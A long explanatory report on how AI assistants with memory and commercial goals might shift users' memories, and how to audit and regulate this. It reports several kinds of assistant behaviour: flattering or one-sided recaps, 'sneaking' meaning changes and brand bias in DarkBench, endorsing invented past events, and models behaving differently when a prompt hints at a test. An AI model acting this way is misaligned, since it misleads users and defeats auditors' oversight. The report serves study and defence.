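
A mild preference at each step can produce a strong one overall. To use invented figures, if the beach had a 90% chance of being kept at each of four steps and the dispute had a 70% chance, the beach would reach the recap 66% of the time and the dispute only 24%. An engineer who checked one step at a time could easily miss this bias. The guest also selects, since she probably photographed the beach and not the reception desk.

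If the assistant leaves the dispute out of the recap but has a note about it, the guest can still find it by asking. If the assistant never wrote a note, she would have to search her old chats, and she would need to remember the dispute to think of searching for it.

### What ChatGPT writes down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the first step. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained copies of their chats under EU data protection law and donated them to the researchers. The chats contained 2,050 stored notes belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

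Only 84 of the notes, or 4%, followed a message in which the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT wrote the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for particular words, so they may have missed a few with unusual wording. Even in conversations that produced at least one note, ChatGPT wrote one after only about one message in eleven.

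The paper's summary describes 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what users had said, but the figure is the average share of a note's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a note could reuse a user's words and reverse her meaning by dropping a "not". The history also included earlier notes that ChatGPT had written. When the researchers compared each note only with what the user had typed in the same conversation, the overlap was 63%.

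In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and mostly agreed. Some notes that looked unsupported may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. In other cases ChatGPT had read too much into a request. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it noted that the user liked Nirvana. Similarly, if a guest asks for somewhere like her last hotel but with a better breakfast, an assistant could record that she liked that hotel.

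These ratings compare the notes with what people typed, not with what happened to them. If the guest pasted her finished review into a chat, a note that she had enjoyed a generous breakfast would count as directly stated.

The ratings also don't cover omissions, so every note could be faithful and the collection could still mislead. About half of the notes described something in the user's mind. Of those, 73% recorded a desire or preference, 14% an emotion and 7% an experience or perception. This fits OpenAI's rules as Dash and colleagues describe them. ChatGPT is supposed to save what will be useful in later conversations and skip short-lived or trivial facts.

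The rule is sensible, but it favours lasting preferences, such as "likes quiet beaches", over single events, such as "argued about a refund in September", and the guest may most need to remember the argument before she books again. The rule doesn't always help the hotel, because a complaint can also be recorded as a lasting preference, such as "avoids this hotel". Nobody has yet tested whether pleasant experiences are more likely than unpleasant ones to end up in the notes.

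### Forgetting what nobody mentions

A guest with a one-sided record may also struggle to remember the dispute without help, because recalling some memories can make related ones harder to recall. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. *Towards Augmented Human Memory* (Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward, 2018) describes the original experiment from 1994. People studied pairs such as "fruit–orange" and "tree–hickory", then practised recalling half the words from half the categories. Twenty minutes later, they remembered the practised words best. They remembered the unpractised words from the practised categories worse than words from categories they hadn't practised at all, so ordinary fading couldn't fully explain the forgetting.

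*Facilitation and impairment of event memory produced by photograph review* (Koutstaal, Schacter and colleagues, 1999) reports the experiment closest to a photo recap. Forty-eight people did 36 small tasks, such as tracing a boomerang or hammering a nail into a block of wood. Two days later, half of them looked three times at photographs of actors doing 18 of the tasks, and used each picture to remember doing the task themselves. The other half copied line drawings. Everyone then wrote down the tasks they could remember.

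People who had seen photographs of half of the 36 tasks recalled 81% of the pictured tasks but only 34% of the rest. People who had seen no photographs recalled 52% of all the tasks. Those who saw photographs therefore remembered slightly more in total, about 21 tasks compared with 19, but about 70% of the tasks they remembered were pictured ones. A recap of the good half of a holiday could similarly leave someone with more memories of the trip, a larger share of them good.

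Written recaps may have a weaker effect. *Post-Event Review in Older and Younger Adults* (Koutstaal, Schacter and colleagues, 1998), an earlier study of filmed events, found that short written descriptions improved later recall as much as photographs did. But its experiments with photographs of those events produced little consistent forgetting of what the review left out.

Listening to someone else's selective account can have the same effect. In *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012) brought together 24 pairs of strangers, who had each described 30 memories in response to cue words such as "happy" and "horrified". Each pair studied one member's memories. One person then repeatedly recalled some of them aloud while the other listened and rated how relevant each was to herself. After a ten-minute puzzle, both tried separately to recall all the memories.

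Speakers and listeners recalled, on average, 71% of the memories the speaker had practised, 30% of the unmentioned memories tied to the same cue words, and 56% of those tied to other cue words. Both groups showed similar amounts of forgetting. In half the pairs, the speaker recounted the listener's own past, as an assistant does in a recap. Stone and colleagues also found the effect in couples and in free conversation.

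One objection is that people in such experiments might remember the events but forget which memories they had given the researchers. According to the review *Controlling unwanted memories*, Somos and colleagues dealt with this by staging 20 team-building games in two places. Practice at recalling some of the games from one place still made people worse at remembering that they had played the other games there.

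Cinel and colleagues took students on a campus tour and pointed out six objects at each stop. Forty of the students later saw photographs of half the objects from half the stops and tried to name them. They forgot some of the objects left out of the photographs, but much less than in the other two experiments.

| Experiment | Reviewed or mentioned | Related but left out | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
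| Koutstaal and colleagues (1999), small tasks | 81% | 34% | 52% |
| Stone and colleagues, personal memories | 71% | 30% | 56% |
| Cinel and colleagues, campus tour, same day | 80% | 53% | 60% |
| Cinel and colleagues, campus tour, a week later | 66% | 40% | 44% |

### The beach and the refund

In an example from Stone and colleagues, Phil and his girlfriend get lost on a mountain and quarrel. Phil leaves out the quarrel when he later tells the story, and both may come to think of themselves as good travelling companions. Similarly, the guest might come to think of the hotel as one where everything went well.

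This goes beyond what the experiments tested. Stone's cue words grouped memories by feeling, so happy memories competed with other happy memories. For the beach to make the refund harder to remember, the guest would have to think back to "the September trip" and recall the beach first. The campus tour is closer to this case because it grouped memories by place, but its objects were neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

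The guest probably also has to do some remembering herself. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, had 28 students study lists of words. After watching a partner's typed answers appear on a screen, the students forgot related words that the partner had left out, but they showed no such forgetting after simply seeing some of the words again. A slideshow that the guest flicks past may therefore cause little forgetting, while an assistant that asks her what she loved about the beach may cause more.

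It is unclear whether an assistant can cause the same forgetting as a human partner. Chen's students believed they were watching another student in the same room. *Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?* (Zhu and Zhang, 2021) found as much forgetting after a recorded video of a speaker as after a live one, but it cites another study in which an audio recording had no effect. None of these experiments used an AI system as the speaker.

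The forgetting also seems to be short-lived. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, it was gone by the next day, and the campus students no longer showed a reliable effect after a week. *Selective memory retrieval in social groups* (Abel and Baeuml, 2015) cites research in which selective recall sometimes helped people remember related material. A single recap in October is therefore unlikely to affect a booking in spring. But an assistant that plans trips can give the recap a few minutes before the guest books, when even a brief lapse could cost her money.

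She could probably still remember the refund if somebody asked. In a second experiment, Koutstaal and colleagues tested recognition and cued recall instead of free recall, and the disadvantage for tasks not shown in the photographs disappeared. An assistant could protect her by asking, before she booked, whether anything had gone wrong last time.

People can also become suspicious when a conversation leaves something out. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, asked people to judge a restaurant that had not disclosed its hygiene grade. People were more critical, and more likely to remember that the grade was missing, if they had learned about the restaurant from a conversation rather than a web page. But this suspicion depends on noticing the omission. Diners may expect a hygiene grade, whereas a pleasant holiday recap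 would give the guest no reason to look for a refund dispute.

No study appears to have followed a real event from an assistant's notes through a recap to what the user later remembered. Dash and colleagues studied an assistant's records but did not test anyone's memory. In the experiments that did test forgetting, researchers or other people made the selections, not an assistant.

### Cameras that record everything

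A wearable camera avoids the bias towards photographing pleasant things. SenseCam, which people wear around the neck, takes a picture every 30 seconds by default, so it would have captured the evening at the reception desk. Cinel and colleagues report that reviewing such pictures has helped healthy people and patients with severe memory problems recall their days. But in some studies it also increased false memories on recognition tests, and researchers are unsure how often the pictures bring back details that people couldn't infer from them.

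A fuller record still requires selection. A camera that takes a picture every 30 seconds takes 1,920 in 16 waking hours. Few people would look through them all, so someone or some software has to choose the highlights.

In a later experiment, Cinel and colleagues had students photograph objects around campus and choose for themselves which to remember and which to forget. A review schedule based on those choices improved recall of the objects they wanted to remember and impaired recall of those they wanted to forget. Someone might welcome this as a way to stop dwelling on a ruined evening, but a company that set the schedule could use it to make it harder for customers to recall their complaints.

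### Reminiscing with a chatbot

Recalling good times has real benefits, and a recap that listed every dispute might spoil them. *REMINI* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot that helps couples, friends and relatives talk about good times they have shared. It builds rapport, asks them to tell the story of a memory, draws out details and reflections, and then summarizes the conversation. In a study of 24 pairs, both Remini and a simpler chatbot that only prompted memories improved people's mood and sense of connection, but Remini improved them more. Its users also told more detailed stories and confided more in each other.

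Remini selects happy memories by design, and its users know that. Jiang and colleagues measured the stories' depth and emotional benefits, not their accuracy, so the extra details could be true memories that the questions helped bring back, or plausible additions. A couple could correct each other's mistakes, a safeguard the hotel guest lacks when she reminisces alone with an assistant.

Users can also choose what is remembered, as people do with "deadbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for at least a month. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant. Interviewees gave the chatbot stories and favourite phrases, and corrected it when it sounded wrong. One woman gave it warm memories of her grandmother but withheld what she considered family shame, so it could return only the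 kind of material she had given it. Another woman said that talking to the chatbot had deepened her memories of her own grandmother.

Some users let unpleasant memories fade on purpose. One said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she did not want him "to become like that". Most interviewees found the conversations comforting, and several used them to say things they had never managed to say in life.

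Li and Lan conclude that users' memories of the dead became idealised and then mixed with material the AI had generated. The interviews are good evidence of how users experience these changes, but weaker evidence that their memories changed, because nobody had recorded what they remembered before they used the chatbot. Mourners often idealise the dead without a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group.

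In the most specific case, the woman who had withheld the family shame showed the chatbot an old photograph. It replied, in her grandmother's voice, that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no memory of this and could not decide whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had invented it, and her grandmother was the person most likely to know.

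## How to test an assistant for memory shaping

The woman who could not place the scarf had no record of that windy day to check. An audit for memory shaping needs a record of each experience, made before anyone talks to an assistant, to test whether the assistant moved people's memories away from it. Nobody seems to have published such an audit, but most of its parts exist in experiments on memory or persuasion.

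### An audit with real guests

Researchers could test in five steps whether an assistant's commercial objective, such as an instruction to favour sponsors or training on bookings, changes how guests remember a hotel.

1. At checkout, guests rate the breakfast, the room and the whole stay from 0 to 10. The researchers also note facts that guests could later get wrong, such as when the buffet ran out.
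2. The researchers randomly assign each guest to an assistant with the commercial objective, the same assistant without it, or no assistant.
3. A few days later, all the guests write a review and a short recap of the stay, using whatever help their group allows.
4. Straight afterwards, and again a week later, guests describe the stay from memory, answer questions about the facts and try to recall the ratings they gave at checkout.
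5. The researchers calculate each guest's favourable memory error and compare the groups.

If *r* is the rating a guest gave at checkout and *m* is the rating she remembers, her favourable memory error is *F* = *m* − *r*. For something that counts against the hotel, such as the number of noisy nights, the sign is reversed. The effect of the commercial objective is the difference between the averages of the two groups that used an assistant:

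D = mean F (with the objective) − mean F (without it)

A positive error in the first group alone would prove little, because memories drift even without an assistant, as they did in the spring break study. The guests who write alone show how large this drift is. If both assistants add the same amount to it, assistants shape memory but the commercial objective isn't the reason.

The audit can also change the memories it measures. Giving an early account helps people remember, as it did in the ChatCharlie experiment, so rating the breakfast at checkout may protect guests against later errors and make the assistant look safer than it is. The first memory test can also make memory worse by introducing false details, as it may have done in the robbery experiment.

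Researchers could measure both problems by skipping the checkout questions for a random half of the guests and the first memory test for another random half. They would have to rely on their own notes about the buffet for guests who weren't asked the checkout questions.

### Why accuracy and opinion are poor substitutes

Counting how many guests remember the breakfast correctly would be simpler, but it can miss a shift that favours the hotel. Suppose guests choose among five descriptions of the breakfast, from very poor to excellent.

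| Invented figures for 100 guests per group | Without the objective | With the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Remember it as one step worse | 20 | 5 |
| Remember it correctly | 60 | 60 |
| Remember it as one step better | 20 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Average favourable memory error | 0 | +0.30 steps |

Similarly, in Braun's second experiment, the advertising did not change accuracy, but students who had seen it still tended to choose better juice.

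When the experience was bad, forgetting alone can produce a favourable memory error that looks like flattery, because people who guess will mostly guess something better, as with Braun's bad juice. Researchers can separate forgetting from flattery by including good stays as well as bad ones. Forgetting should make guests remember good breakfasts as worse and bad ones as better, whereas flattery should make them remember both as better, at least until their ratings reach the top of the scale.

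Asking guests what they now think of the hotel would not be an adequate test either, because opinions and memories can change separately. For example, a guest who only cared about the beach may come to remember a full buffet without thinking any better of the hotel.

People's opinions of the assistant are no better a guide. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot replies, cites an experiment by Tang and colleagues with 179 people. They often missed advertisements in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the undisclosed ones.

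### How many people an audit needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to be able to detect:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations of individual guests' errors. A difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the extra 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of passing it. The numerator is 15.68.

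| Difference to detect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |

An effect of 1.0 standard deviation is about the size of the one in Braun's bad-juice condition, which was 1.12 steps. If the students' choices were as scattered as random guesses, Braun's effect would be nearer 0.8 standard deviations, and an audit would need 25 people per group. An assistant's effect is likely to be much smaller, and halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

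Even so, outside researchers auditing memory could need far fewer people than a company testing sales. In the invented rebooking example, an A/B test needed about 6,500 users per group to detect the extra bookings from a flattering recap. If guests' memory errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the recap's half-point effect on remembered enjoyment is a *d* of 0.33, and about 140 guests per group would be enough to detect it.

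This advantage disappears if flattering errors are rare. If only one recap in 20 contained such an error, the average shift would be 0.025 points and each group would need about 56,000 guests. For rare errors, it makes more sense to search the assistant's replies first, then test the memories of people who received a suspicious one.

### Human studies of AI manipulation

Google DeepMind has run the closest existing studies, although they measured beliefs and choices, not memory. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden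 goal of moving their opinions in one direction.

For half of the people who used Gemini, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Everyone then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by staking part of a bonus on the investment they had chosen.

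Gemini had the most effect on investment decisions, where people who talked to either version of it were more likely to switch sides and to stake their bonus than people who read the cards. Gemini had the least effect on supplement choices, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an audit in one country may not predict the results in another.

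The policy discussions provide the most useful result for a memory audit. Manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not, but the two versions did not differ reliably in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in belief. Auditors who only count suspicious phrases in an assistant's recaps could therefore misjudge how the recaps affect users.

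The design would need changes to test for memory shaping. Akbulut and colleagues had no group that talked to Gemini without a hidden goal, so their comparison with the cards combines the effect of the goal with the effect of having a conversation. Participants gave their final opinions in the same session, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. The experiments averaged about 370 people per group, enough to detect a memory shift of about 0.2 standard deviations but not one of 0.05.

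### Paired prompts and simulated users

Tests without human subjects can measure how often an assistant produces the kind of reply that might change someone's memory, but not whether anyone's memory changed. They are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times.

The simplest test is a paired prompt. Researchers twice give an assistant the same past chats about a September trip, including the beach, the empty buffet and the refund dispute, and ask for a recap. In one of the two versions, the assistant's instructions favour the hotel. The researchers then compare how many pleasant and unpleasant facts each recap keeps, and how many details it invents. To detect a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of recaps with invented details, they would need about 1,140 recaps from each version.

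In their airline tests, Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's existing preference for an airline could not look like an effect of sponsorship, a precaution worth copying. They also varied the customer. On average, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor, a difference that a test with one standard customer would have missed. *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated these tests, fixed the number of trials in advance and stored every reply, which lets others rescore them.

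An advertisement can also affect a model's recommendations when the model hasn't been told to promote the product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of replies that chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%.

Auditors can also create simulated users with a known past. For example, a program posing as a hotel guest tells the assistant about a bad breakfast in September, then returns in spring to plan another trip. The auditors check what the assistant then says about the hotel. This tests the whole path from chat to stored memory to recap, which a single prompt does not.

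*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a way to limit bias from simulated users. The researchers took personas from survey data and compared results within each persona. If the program that plays a guest is too cheerful, it is probably too cheerful with both sponsored and ordinary replies, so subtracting one result from the other cancels the error. The error would not cancel if sponsored replies made the program behave more oddly than ordinary ones did.

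Gemini used manipulative techniques more often when Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones. Simulated participants also don't forget experiences as people do, so their later answers are not evidence about human memory.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Two benchmarks already cover parts of the problem. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants overuse what they have stored about a user. Of its 1,700 questions, 200 are about things the user supposedly did that are not in the stored memory. A language model scored each answer from 0, if the assistant went along completely with the invention, to 100, if it fully resisted.

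| Model | Without stored memory | With stored memory (range of four systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 22.2–26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0–17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 16.7–26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 18.5–25.8 |

All four models became more likely to endorse an invented event when they had stored memory, even though the notes gave them something to check it against. Hu and colleagues found that models gave retrieved notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length, and that the retrieved notes often had little to do with the question. A model might therefore treat a note about a similar event as support for one that never happened.

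An assistant may therefore confirm a guest's mistake when it could have corrected it. If she asks for another hotel "with a breakfast as good as last time", it might agree that the breakfast was good. But *OP-Bench* uses single synthetic questions and outdated models, and it doesn't compare pleasant inventions with unpleasant ones. An auditor could make that comparison by inventing equal numbers of good and bad memories and checking whether the assistant endorses the good ones more often.

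*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for manipulative habits with 660 prompts in six categories. The relevant category for a draft review is "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text it was only supposed to rephrase or summarise. Three language models acted as judges and found sneaking in 79% of the relevant conversations, with rates ranging from 52% for GPT-4o to 94% for two Gemini 1.5 models. Brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products, averaged 29%.

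Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. Their scoring for sneaking also ignores the direction of the slant, so a summary that made a hotel sound worse would count the same as one that made it sound better. Companies have since replaced all the models, but an audit should still avoid judging an assistant with a model from the same family. The Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two towards brand bias in Gemini's replies.

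### Rewards and A/B test records

Auditors with access to a company's systems could test a training objective directly. They could write pairs of recaps that differ in one detail, such as an empty buffet in one and a generous breakfast in the other, and attach the original chat in which the guest complained about the buffet. If the model that scores replies during training usually gives the inaccurate recap a higher score, training favours the error, even if no user has seen it yet.

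A company's A/B tests would provide evidence from real conversations. Auditors would want to know which signals the company used to pick each winner, and whether they included ad clicks or purchases. They could then compare recaps from the winning and losing versions with what users had said at the time. If the winning version added more errors that made experiences sound pleasant, the company would have selected for those errors, even if unintentionally. A survey of users from both groups could show whether their memories also differed, but only if the company had recorded who saw which version.

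### Obstacles to an audit

Outsiders usually can't do any of this. Users can obtain their own chats, as the 80 people in the study of ChatGPT's stored notes did, but those chats don't include the training rewards or the A/B test results. Wider access depends on the law or the company's consent.

Outsiders also can't switch off an assistant's commercial objective. The nearest substitute is for researchers to ask randomly chosen participants on ChatGPT's Free plan to turn advertisements off. Turning them off also lowers message limits, so this would test the combined effect of both changes. It would not test the effect of training, because both groups would presumably talk to the same trained model.

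Human experiments also raise an ethical problem. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and supplements in their studies, had an ethics committee review the work, and ended with an explanatory video and a quiz to make sure participants understood what had happened. That should correct a mistaken belief about an imaginary supplement, but it may not undo a false memory of someone's own holiday, since warnings seldom remove the misinformation effect completely.

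Researchers could limit the harm by staging a small experience, such as a tasting or a guided walk, and giving participants their original ratings and photographs at the end. They could also let the assistant behave normally instead of planting errors, which would expose participants to little more than they already encounter in daily use. Participants would still have to consent without knowing exactly what the study was about, because people who know it concerns false memories will be on their guard.

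Personalised replies make it hard to generalise from one conversation, and an average can hide bad treatment of a few users, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Auditors testing an assistant with stored memory should therefore recruit people with varied histories, keep every transcript and decide beforehand which groups to examine separately. If they looked at dozens of groups afterwards, they would find a few alarming results by chance.

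Finally, a model may behave differently if something in a prompt suggests a test, which could be as little as a hotel that doesn't exist or a guest who types in perfect paragraphs. Auditors can use real hotels and put the important question among ordinary ones. They can also compare the model's replies with those in chats that real users have donated. If the donated recaps are more flattering than the ones from the audit, the audit probably isn't measuring normal behaviour.

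### Has anyone outside OpenAI verified answer independence?

No outside verification of answer independence seems to have been published, so the main evidence for it is still OpenAI's own account of its separate advertising system.

OpenAI also says that advertisements are always labelled and visually separate from the answer. In an August 2026 audit, reported in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements from more than 127,000 conversations. They found the advertisements clearly separated from ChatGPT's text.

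*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is mainly about who sees advertisements. Accounts that represented people with lower incomes were more likely to get them, and the odds fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income. The audit does not test the larger promise that advertising doesn't influence answers, because an answer can be clearly separated from an advertisement and still favour the advertiser.

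MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports a slightly more relevant figure from the search analytics company SE Ranking. When an advertisement appeared, ChatGPT's answer cited the advertiser as a source 3.63% of the time, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. The low figure is mildly reassuring, but SE Ranking did not report how often ChatGPT cited the same companies when they were not advertising. Without that comparison, even a high figure could just mean that advertisers had relevant websites.

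In January 2026, US Senator Ed Markey asked OpenAI whether it had, or planned, any commercial agreement that would influence how ChatGPT is trained or what it recommends (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A clear answer would make it easier to hold OpenAI to its promise, but it would still be only the company's own statement.

Researchers could test OpenAI's promise of answer independence without its help. A hotel could agree to advertise on ChatGPT only in randomly chosen weeks, while the researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions about the hotel every week. ChatGPT's replies vary, so the researchers would need many from each week. They should also ask a follow-up question after an advertisement appears, in case the model that writes the answers can read the advertisement. Warmer descriptions in the advertising weeks would be evidence against answer independence. If there were no difference,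 the promise would look more credible for that hotel and those weeks, but advertising revenue could still influence how OpenAI trains its next model.

To check that, an assessor would need to see the training rewards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems, had begun work inside the company under agreed rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI says their work covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. With the same kind of access, an assessor could find out whether advertising data reach the model that writes ChatGPT's answers.

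## Which laws and company rules apply, and what they leave open

Suppose assessors inside an AI company found that its assistant was making hotel guests remember their stays as better than they were. Whether the company had broken a law would depend on how this happened. In the false breakfast case, the assistant tells a guest that she enjoyed her breakfast, although the buffet was empty. In the one-sided recap case, it describes her afternoons on the beach accurately but leaves out her refund dispute. In the learned habit case, training on approval or bookings has taught the assistant to describe past stays too favorably in general, though nobody at the company asked for this.

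Lawmakers don't seem to have considered memory when they wrote the relevant laws, and no regulator is known to have brought a case about it. Applying general rules on manipulation and misleading advertising here therefore involves some guesswork, and a court might decide differently.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and require case-by-case assessment. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. In non-binding guidelines published two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission lists the conditions for this ban, which must all be met and have a plausible causal link between them. Any assistant on the market meets the condition that someone must sell or use the AI system, but the other conditions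 are harder to meet.

| Condition | False breakfast | One-sided recap | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably not, if it is a stray error | Arguable | Probably |
| The technique materially distorts behaviour | Yes, if she books because of it | Yes, if she books because of it | Depends on how strong the effect is |
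| It does so by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Probably | Probably, if she has forgotten the dispute | Probably, for the guests it misleads |
| Significant harm is reasonably likely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely, even with millions of users |

The guidelines count false information as a deceptive technique if it deceives people and influences what they do. But they make an exception for a generative system that "incidentally" produces false statements, as language models do when they hallucinate. The exception is most likely to apply if the provider has told users about the system's limits, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. Hotel breakfasts are not a sensitive area, so a single invented breakfast would probably fall under the exception.

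The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A recap that dwells on the beach could do this. But every summary leaves something out, so a regulator would need a reason to think this omission steered the guest and didn't just save space.

The guidelines are clearest about habits a system learns in training. The ban covers systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it, and the Commission mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback as one way a system could learn to do this. Williams and colleagues observed something close to this when they trained models on simulated approval. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is again exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A habit that training rewarded is harder to call incidental, although a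 company could argue that it had rewarded warmth and that the false details were an accidental side effect.

A technique's likely distortion of behaviour must be substantial, but it need not be intended or have happened yet. In the invented rebooking example, flattering recaps raised bookings from 20% to 22%. A company could call that a minor influence, while a regulator could answer that two guests in every hundred had booked a stay they would otherwise have refused. Under the guidelines, authorities normally consider the effect on the average person in the affected group, which favours the company. They can also consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised, as with a recap of someone's own holiday.

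According to the Commission, to make an informed decision people must understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. A guest who wrongly remembers a full buffet is mistaken about what she would be buying. She also doesn't know that the assistant gave her that idea, so her decision would probably not count as informed.

In all three cases, the obstacle is the requirement that the harm be significant. Financial harm counts, and under the guidelines authorities should consider how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm can be reversed. But the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant in each case". In the earlier example with 100 guests, those who returned because of advertising lost an average of €30 each. With a million guests, the company's gain would be large, but each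 guest's loss would still be small.

The ban could apply when changing a memory leads to more serious harm. For example, a user might hand over her savings again if she comes to remember a ruinous investment adviser as helpful, or retake a medicine if she forgets how badly it affected her.

National authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are high, the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, but a guest has no reason to complain if she believes her false memory.

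### Misleading customers after a sale

EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so it could cover a €30 loss. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to change their decisions. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, notes that the existing rules cover practices before, during and after a transaction. They protect decisions such as whether to keep a product or use a contractual right. The directive could therefore apply whether a false memory made the guest drop her refund claim or book again.

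A company can break these rules by giving a single customer one wrong answer. In a 2015 case, a customer who wanted to cancel his contract with the Hungarian company UPC asked which period his last bill covered, and UPC told him the wrong dates. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice, even though UPC had not meant to deceive him and nobody else had received the information. On that reasoning, a lack of intent would not excuse either the false breakfast or the learned habit.

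It is harder to say whether an assistant's reply is a commercial practice at all. The directive covers conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A hotel's own chatbot promotes the hotel. If an independent assistant earns a commission on the booking, its reply is at least closely connected with a sale. But if ChatGPT misdescribes the hotel's breakfast and nobody has paid for the reply, OpenAI could argue that it gave a faulty answer and promoted nothing. A consumer authority could respond that answers are the service OpenAI supplies. The DSA Observatory (2026) has proposed widening the definition to all the influences, designs and interactions that people meet online, which would include such replies.

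The one-sided recap would fall under the rules on misleading omissions, which cover information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The European Commission also cites a ruling that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts a decision. Whether the same recap is lawful or misleading could therefore depend on what the guest asks. She doesn't need to hear about the refund if she wants a caption for her beach photographs, but she may well need to if she asks whether to book the same hotel.

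A court would also have to decide how the average consumer would treat an assistant's account of her past. The law assumes that she is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, so a company could argue that she would trust her own memory over the assistant's account. Research on misinformation suggests that many reasonable people would not notice that the two conflict. The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. In its *Consumer Checklist* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU to go further and define the average consumer in a way that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online.

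### Interfaces, advertising and researchers' access to data

The Digital Services Act bans online interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but the ban would rarely apply to an AI assistant's conversations with users. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban covers only online platforms and excludes anything that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already governs. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and an assistant doesn't do that when it talks privately with a user. The Act's requirement to label each advertisement and name who paid for it also applies only to online platforms.

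Stricter duties apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission designates as very large. To qualify, a service needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. A designated company must assess the risks its service poses to society, including risks to consumer protection, and must give approved researchers data to study them. Those researchers could ask for the A/B test records needed to audit memory shaping. The company could object that the records contain trade secrets, and the researchers would have to show that shifting people's memories of their purchases poses a risk to society as well as to individual customers.

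### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

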